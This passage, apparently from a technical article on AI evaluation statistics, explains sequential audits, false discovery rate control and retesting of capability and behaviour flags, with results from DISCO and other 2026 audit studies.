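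That division can reduce the number of cases the auditor needs. Suppose the auditor spends 30 cases on groups with an accuracy of 0.9 before finding the group with an accuracy of 0.6. An e-process that bets from the start typically falls to about 0.00002 and needs about 84 more cases to reach 20. If the auditor reserved a hundredth of the stake for a bet starting at case 31, that bet has to grow 2,000-fold to reach 20, which takes about 47 cases.

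#### Passing an audit

The paper proves that before case m, no valid test can reject the auditor's null with probability above the test's permitted error rate, because the auditor might still find a failure mode by the deadline. From case m onward, a second e-process bets that the system will succeed. The audit ends when either e-process reaches 20.

The two nulls can't both be true, since an auditor can't find a failure mode that doesn't exist. Each test can therefore use a 5% error rate without a correction for multiple testing. Both nulls can be false, however, if the system has a failure mode that the auditor misses. The system then passes the audit because of the auditor's limitations.

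Passing shows only that at least one group the auditor chose from case m onward had an average score of at least q. It becomes evidence that no failure mode exists if the auditor is strong enough. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows, if the auditor ends up sampling from failing groups whenever a failure mode exists. They warn against calling a system robust because it passed a weak audit.

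#### The experiments

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated accuracies. The threshold was 0.85, and the failure mode was in chemistry, where accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.40 in the most severe case and from 0.60 to 0.77 in the mildest. The auditor could label up to 250 questions and trained a small neural network to predict which ones the system would get wrong. Of the four e-processes, the one that combined estimated accuracies with several starting times detected failure modes most often. An auditor who already knew the failing group needed only about 15 to 25 cases.

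Two less adaptive auditors, one of which sampled evenly across known groups, often passed systems that had a failure mode. When no failure mode existed, all the methods usually passed the system, but the stronger auditors took longer. They keep finding the system's weakest areas, so evidence for a pass builds up more slowly.

The second experiment audited a language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories, and 11 categories were below the 83% threshold. The same e-process performed best, and its auditor increasingly sampled the categories with low accuracy, although it had no prior information about which these were. A third experiment, on an image classifier for birds, showed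 similar trends.

#### An overall verdict or a list of flags

The framework can also test for dangerous capabilities if the evaluator reverses the scores. The null hypothesis for the model is then that its success rate is at most 0.10 on every sufficiently common kind of task, and the auditor searches for a kind on which the rate is higher.

By making one overall claim, the evaluator can pool evidence that is too weak to support separate flags. Suppose an auditor tries five kinds of task with ten new prompts each, and the model's true success rate is 0.3 on all of them. With the likelihood-ratio bet, each kind typically reaches an e-value of about 4.7. At an FDR limit of 10%, e-BH requires an e-value of at least 10 for each kind to flag all five, and higher e-values to flag fewer, so the evaluator flags nothing. The product of the five e-values is about 2,200, which is very strong evidence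 that the model's success rate exceeds 0.10 on at least one kind of task.

The overall result doesn't establish which kind. The group the auditor sampled most is a natural candidate, but the auditor chose it based on earlier responses, so the auditor needs a separate test on new prompts before naming it as a capability.

A list of flags also cannot show that a model has passed, as an audit can. The list may be empty only because the tests had too few prompts, whereas passing an audit means rejecting the auditor's null, which requires positive evidence of adequate scores. For dangerous capabilities, a pass would mean that a stated search had its full budget and then sampled at least one kind of task on which the model's success rate was at or below the threshold.

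The findings of both approaches depend on where the prompts come from. If the auditor writes the cases instead of drawing them from real use, Zhou and colleagues recommend stating the conclusion in terms of the process that generated the cases. A failing group might be common among the auditor's prompts but make up far less than 5% of real tasks. DISCO's prompts also come from a language model, so its flags apply to the kind of prompts that model writes for each hypothesis.

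## Checking flags on fresh samples to see how many are spurious

An evaluator can estimate how many flags on a particular list are spurious by retesting every flag on fresh samples, without knowing which capabilities the model really has. This check is useful because all the guarantees so far depend on valid p-values or e-values, which an evaluator can't be certain of having. Even when they are valid, an FDR limit applies to the average over many runs, not to the list from one run.

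### Two ways to count spurious flags

The simplest method is to compute a new p-value for each flag from fresh responses and count the flags that miss p ≤ 0.05. The other common method is a formula that the statistician John Storey published in 2002. If a flag is spurious and its success rate is exactly at the threshold, its retest p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.5 half the time. A real capability rarely has a p-value that high. Each p-value above 0.5 therefore stands for about two spurious flags. In general, for R flags and a cutoff λ,

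estimated spurious share = (number of retest p-values above λ) / (R × (1 − λ)).

Suppose we retest 10 flags on fresh samples. Seven have p-values of at most 0.05, one has a p-value of 0.20, and two have p-values above 0.5. Counting the three flags above 0.05 as spurious gives an estimate of 30%. Storey's estimator with λ = 0.5 uses the two p-values above 0.5 and gives 2/(10 × 0.5) = 40%.

The two methods make different errors. The table shows how much one flag adds, on average, to each method's count of spurious flags. The ideal is 1 if the capability is absent and 0 if it is real. Each retest uses one response to each of 100 new prompts, and the null hypothesis is that the success rate is at most 0.10.

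| True success rate | Capability | Simple count | Storey's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Absent | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 0.10 | Absent | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | Real | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | Real | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The simple count overstates the spurious share when real capabilities are only slightly above the threshold, because many of them fail the retest. Storey's estimator mostly avoids this, but it counts a flag almost twice when its true rate is far below the threshold. Madras and colleagues, who used both methods to check their discovery procedure DISCO, describe both weaknesses.

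Whole-number counts cause a further error. Ten successes in 100 give a p-value of 0.549, just above the cutoff, and counting every such result in full would raise the 1.00 in the table to 1.17. Madras and colleagues correct this by giving results at the boundary a partial weight, here 0.37. *Multiple testing with discrete data* (2014) distinguishes this error from the one caused by real effects with large p-values. Reducing the second error requires knowing how the p-values of real effects are distributed.

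The choice of λ involves a trade-off between bias and noise. *Estimation of Proportion of Null Hypotheses Under Dependence* (2024) gives the value that Storey's estimator approaches as the number of tests grows. If s is the true spurious share and q is the chance that a real capability's p-value exceeds λ, the limit is

s + (1 − s) × q/(1 − λ).

A low λ makes q larger, so the estimate is too high. Raising λ leaves fewer p-values to count, which makes the estimate noisier, as *Bias corrected estimators for proportion of true null hypotheses under exponential model* (2020) notes. The simple count is Storey's estimator with λ at 0.05, multiplied by 0.95.

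With λ at 0.5, Storey's estimator is noisy for short lists of flags. Suppose 4 of 10 flags are spurious, with true rates exactly at the threshold, and the real capabilities always pass. The estimator then gives the correct 40% in only about 38% of retests, and 0% or 80% in one retest out of eight. The simple count gives 40% in 81% of retests. Retesting every flag on the same draw of prompts adds more noise, because an easy draw makes every flag more likely to pass.

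An evaluator can also estimate the spurious share from retest e-values. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) developed this method in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* to judge an AI agent's decisions when nobody can observe which ones were correct. In a simple case that corresponds to λ = 0.5, each flag adds 2 − e to the estimated number of spurious flags, or zero if e is above 2. When a capability is absent, its e-value averages at most 1, so its flag adds at least 1 on average. The total is therefore, on average, at least the true number of spurious flags. If two of ten flags have retest e-values of 0.3 and 0.8 and the rest are above 2, the estimated share is (1.7 + 1.2)/10 = 29%. Storey's estimator, applied to the reciprocals of the e-values, gives 40%. Cho and colleagues prove that their estimate is never higher than Storey's. Their method also allows dependent tests and early stopping.

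### The same prompts or new ones

The right way to retest a claim about a fixed list of prompts is to draw new responses to those same prompts. If the claim is about the population the prompts were drawn from, this retest can rule out a lucky sample of responses but not a lucky sample of prompts.

For instance, the earlier model that solves only tasks resembling published examples would pass every retest on the same easy set of prompts. A flag that passes on the old prompts but clearly fails on new ones suggests that the old prompts were unusually easy, or that the developer had trained the model on them.

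Checking a hypothesis against the responses that suggested it is a weaker test than checking it against new ones. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) looked for differences between models in responses to 1,000 prompts from real chats, then scored each proposed difference on 500 other prompts. It also reports how many proposals a judge accepted on the original data, but only as a consistency check.

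The results also show why rare behaviors need larger retests. One hypothesis was that a model trained on risky financial advice gives harmful advice more often than the original model. This hypothesis identified the correct model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. A retest with 100 prompts would include only three or four such cases.

New prompts don't remove errors that both rounds share. If the same writer produces both sets, the retest supports a claim only about that writer's prompts. If the grader marks 5% of failures as passes, the retest would also confirm about 38% of spurious flags at the 0.10 threshold, instead of 4%.

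### Retesting patterns that AI agents proposed

The experiments by Madras and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of spurious flags in AI evaluation. A language model, the discovery agent, searched for patterns in a target model's behavior on five tasks:

- **Word Count:** dishes for which the target writes a shorter recipe in English than in French more than 10% of the time.
- **Hedging:** contested topics on which more than 33% of answers contain no hedging words.
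- **Cats:** prompts that produce disproportionately many orange cats when they don't specify a color.
- **Handedness:** activities for which the target draws disproportionately many right-handed people.
- **Symmetry:** kinds of half-finished pattern that the target completes correctly more or less than 90% of the time.

The first two are text tasks and the other three are image tasks. The discovery agents were Gemini, GPT and Claude models on Word Count and Gemini models on the other tasks. Each search had a budget of 400 to 900 queries.

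A separate agent then retested every flag. It saw the hypothesis but not the original evidence, and was told to try to disprove the claim as well as prove it. It wrote 100 new queries, scored the answers and ran a statistical test. A flag counted as verified if p was at most 0.05. The FDR figures come from Storey's estimator with λ = 0.5, averaged over runs.

Five of the methods had no statistical control. In self-report, the target describes its own behavior. Uniform probing spreads queries evenly over fixed categories, and repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories but draws several answers per query. Adaptive red teaming writes each batch of difficult queries in response to the last. The investigator agent does the same and keeps a log of everything it has seen. Madras and colleagues ran each of these five alone and with e-BH, which used half the budget for testing. They also ran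 three methods that update an e-value for each hypothesis during the search: DISCO, the simpler BUW-EBH, and a per-test rule that flags any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10. The target FDR was 10%.

| Method | Text: flags | Verified | FDR | Images: flags | Verified | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 7.5 | 1.0 | 93% | 8.1 | 3.6 | 67% |
| Uniform probing | 6.0 | 1.3 | 70% | 6.6 | 2.0 | 67% |
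| Repeated-sample probing | 7.5 | 2.2 | 63% | 8.0 | 2.6 | 59% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 7.5 | 3.1 | 45% | 8.1 | 3.7 | 51% |
| Investigator agent | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% | 8.1 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Self-report + e-BH | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1% | 3.1 | 2.4 | 19% |
| Uniform probing + e-BH | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 7% |
| Repeated-sample probing + e-BH | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 10% |
| Adaptive red teaming + e-BH | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0% | 3.1 | 2.7 | 10% |
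| Investigator agent + e-BH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 10% |
| Per-test rule | 8.4 | 7.9 | 1% | 6.1 | 5.9 | 1% |
| BUW-EBH | 4.7 | 4.4 | 1% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0% | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1% |

Without correction, the estimated FDR ranged from 27% to 93% on text and from 51% to 67% on images. With e-BH, it fell to at most 2% on text and to between 7% and 19% on images. The loss of true discoveries averaged 36% but varied widely between methods. On text, adaptive red teaming lost about a sixth of its verified discoveries, while uniform probing lost three quarters. DISCO controlled the FDR and still verified more patterns than any of the five uncorrected methods.

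#### How far to trust the estimates

Simply counting the flags that fail the retest gives averages similar to Storey's for the uncorrected methods, between 38% and 84% on text and between 49% and 62% on images. But the two estimates sometimes differ widely on a single task. When Claude ran adaptive red teaming on Word Count, 23% of flags failed the retest but Storey's estimate was 8%, which suggests that many of the failures were near misses. For self-report on Handedness, 49% failed and Storey's estimate was 72%. Many of those flags were probably far from true, so Storey's estimator counted them almost twice. The true share of spurious flags is probably closer to half.

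The very low figures for the corrected methods may be slightly too low, because Madras and colleagues cap each run's estimate at 100%, which distorts the results for runs with few flags. If a run's only flag is spurious and its true rate is exactly at the threshold, the capped Storey estimate is 100% half the time and zero the other half, so it averages about 50% when it should average 100%. The simple count is safer here, and it puts the corrected methods at 3% to 9% on text, including 3% for DISCO.

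Runs without flags also lower the FDR, because their false discovery proportion is zero by definition. Uniform probing with e-BH averaged 0.43 text flags per run, of which 0.31 passed the retest. About 28% of all its flags failed, but the share that failed averaged only 9% per run. A reader who sees only the reports that contain flags will see a higher proportion of spurious flags than the FDR.

#### Why some corrected methods exceeded the target

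Self-report with e-BH had an average estimated FDR of 19% on images, almost twice the 10% target. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 34%, so chance could explain the excess. Chance is less likely to explain it on Handedness, where the estimate was 29% with an interval from 19% to 42%. Adaptive red teaming and repeated-sample probing also had intervals entirely above 10% on that task.

Madras and colleagues suspect that the problem sometimes lay in the hypotheses. The e-BH guarantee covers the exact claim tested first, but the second agent had only the text of the hypothesis and designed its own queries and test. If the text was vague, the two agents may have tested different claims. DISCO's instructions required each hypothesis to state how to measure the behavior and what baseline to use, while the instructions for the five simpler methods asked only for precise, testable predictions.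 DISCO and BUW-EBH both had estimated FDRs of 0% on Handedness, so the task was probably not the problem.

One of the published examples also suggests that the baseline could change between a flag and its retest. A flag on Symmetry was for an image model completing circles correctly more than 90% of the time. It passed the retest with 100 successes in 100 attempts and a reported p-value of 0.047. With a baseline of 90%, the p-value would be about 0.00003. A baseline of 97% would give about 0.047, so the retest may have been stricter than the original claim. To avoid such mismatches, an evaluator should save the null hypothesis, the scoring rule and the source of the prompts with every flag, and reuse all three in the retest.

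Some flags were clearly spurious. Self-report flagged an image model's accuracy as dropping well below 90% on dense patterns and dark backgrounds, but the model succeeded on 99 of 100 retests. In contrast, DISCO and BUW-EBH flagged low accuracy on vertically stacked symbols, and the model succeeded on only 70 of 100 retests.

#### Why the per-test rule did well

The per-test rule doesn't correct for the number of hypotheses, yet its estimated FDR was only 1%. One reason is that an e-value of 10 requires strong evidence. With the calibrator e = 0.5/√p, a single batch reaches 10 only if its p-value is at most 0.0025, the Bonferroni cutoff for 40 tests at a 10% error rate. Later batches give a pattern that doesn't exist more chances to reach 10, but its overall chance of doing so can still be far below the permitted 10%.

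The other reason is that many of the proposed patterns were real. On Handedness, the budget allowed at most 20 hypotheses, and the per-test rule produced an average of 11.6 verified flags. Suppose an agent tests 30 hypotheses, and the chance of reaching the flagging threshold of 10 is 1% for an absent pattern and 60% for a real one. About 2% of the expected flags are spurious if half the patterns are real, compared with about a third if only one is real.

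Madras and colleagues also ran a synthetic study in which real patterns were much rarer. Each hypothesis was a point in an abstract space, and a query succeeded 25% of the time unless the point was near one of a few hidden "behaviors". They tuned each method's settings to find as many behaviors as possible, then measured its errors over 1,000 new runs. DISCO and BUW-EBH stayed within FDR limits of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, while the per-test rule exceeded them. Because the tuning rewarded finding behaviors, it may also have favored riskier settings. A suite that tests for dangerous capabilities the model mostly lacks is closer to this study than to the search for habits, so the per-test rule's good results in that search don't justify skipping correction in such a suite.

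### Failure rates in other audits

Several other studies from 2026 have checked findings on new data. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* compared models before and after three kinds of modification. It used a language model to propose one difference for each of 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, then tested the proposals on held-out prompts, using BH at 5%.

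*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a language model's summaries of how agents' behavior changed during training. A summary passed if it helped a judge answer questions about samples of that behavior more accurately, with p below 0.05.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to find faults in 32 models that predict outcomes after a stroke. They could check its reports by querying the models directly. They also took the unexpected medical relationships it found and tested them on patients who entered the trial later.

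*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) used held-out data to check 30 specific predictions about how language models label text. Ten were predictions of no effect.

| Study | Findings checked | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects* | Differences after training on another model's reasoning | 20% |
| Same | Differences after editing ten facts | 70% |
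| Same | Differences after removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 100% |
| *Data-Centric Interpretability* | 14 summaries of changes during training | 79% |
| Liu and Yang | 1,089 reported problems in clinical models | 60% |
| Same | 601 unexpected medical relationships | 89% |
| *When the Text Is Silent* | 30 predictions fixed in advance | 3% |

Most of these findings were proposals that had not yet passed a statistical test, so the figures are failure rates for untested proposals, not FDRs of a controlled procedure. The first three rows show that the rate depends heavily on how much there is to find. All three used the same procedure, but the first modification changed the model broadly, while the third changed very little that those prompts could reveal.

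The share of flags that turn out to be spurious also depends on how large an effect must be to count. In Liu and Yang's study, 60% of reported problems failed, but most of those were real features of the models that were smaller than the preset minimum. Only 15% of all reports described something absent from the model. The medical relationships were less reliable, with only 11% holding in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Keeping only those that also held in the original patient data raised the figure to 33%.

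The one finding that failed its retest in *When the Text Is Silent* was probably real. Its estimated effect was 15 percentage points, with an uncorrected confidence interval that excluded zero, but it lost significance after correction for multiple tests. Uncorrected retest p-values are therefore better for estimating the spurious share, because correction makes more real findings fail.

Passing a retest doesn't show that every part of a description is right. In a controlled experiment, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects* gave a model a hidden persona and searched for differences from the original model. Nearly all the proposed differences passed the retest, but on average only 65% of the prompt groups yielded a description that matched the persona. The other groups mostly yielded descriptions of related but vaguer traits.

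### Retesting flags from a capability suite

No published study appears to have retested the flags from a suite of dangerous-capability tests on fresh samples and reported how many failed. The nearest evidence is from Symmetry, the only one of Madras and colleagues' five tasks that measures what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave. The uncorrected methods had estimated FDRs of 41% to 94% on Symmetry. DISCO averaged only 1.1 flags per run, with an estimated FDR of 0%, but they ran each method only five times, which is too little data to show that a corrected capability suite has few spurious flags.

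The measured rates don't carry over directly to a dangerous-capability suite. Experts choose its tests in advance, so there are no speculative proposals to filter out, which should lower the spurious share. But the model may lack most of the capabilities being tested, which should raise it.

A single suite will also rarely produce enough flags to estimate what share of them are spurious. With three flags and λ at 0.5, Storey's estimator can give only 0%, 67% or, after capping, 100%. Pooling retests from many suites would give a more useful estimate, and developers could make this possible by publishing their retest p-values.

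For a single suite, the retest is more useful for deciding which flags to confirm. Suppose an evaluator tests 40 capabilities with one response to each of 50 prompts, flags those with at least ten successes, and retests each flagged capability on 100 new prompts. The evaluator confirms a flag if the retest has at least 16 successes, the cutoff for p ≤ 0.05.

| Rule | False confirmation at a true rate of 0.10 | Detection at a true rate of 0.20 |
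|---|---|---|
| Ten successes in 50, no retest | 2.5% | 56% |
| Bonferroni: thirteen successes in 50 | 0.10% | 19% |
| Ten in 50, then 16 in 100 new prompts | 0.10% | 48% |

Across 40 tests, the two-stage rule keeps the chance of any spurious confirmation below 5%, as Bonferroni does, but detects far more of the real capabilities. The 5% limit holds however the tests depend on one another, as long as each retest is independent of the first round. If 8 capabilities have a true rate of 0.20 and the other 32 have a rate of 0.10, about five flags need retesting, which takes about 530 new prompts in addition to the original 2,000.

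The evaluator has to fix both cutoffs in advance and run only one retest per flag. Repeating a failed retest until it passes would give a spurious flag more chances to pass by luck. A failed retest also doesn't show that the capability is absent, since a model with a true rate of 0.15 fails this retest 57% of the time. If the capability is dangerous, the evaluator should keep the flag, report it as unconfirmed, and investigate further.
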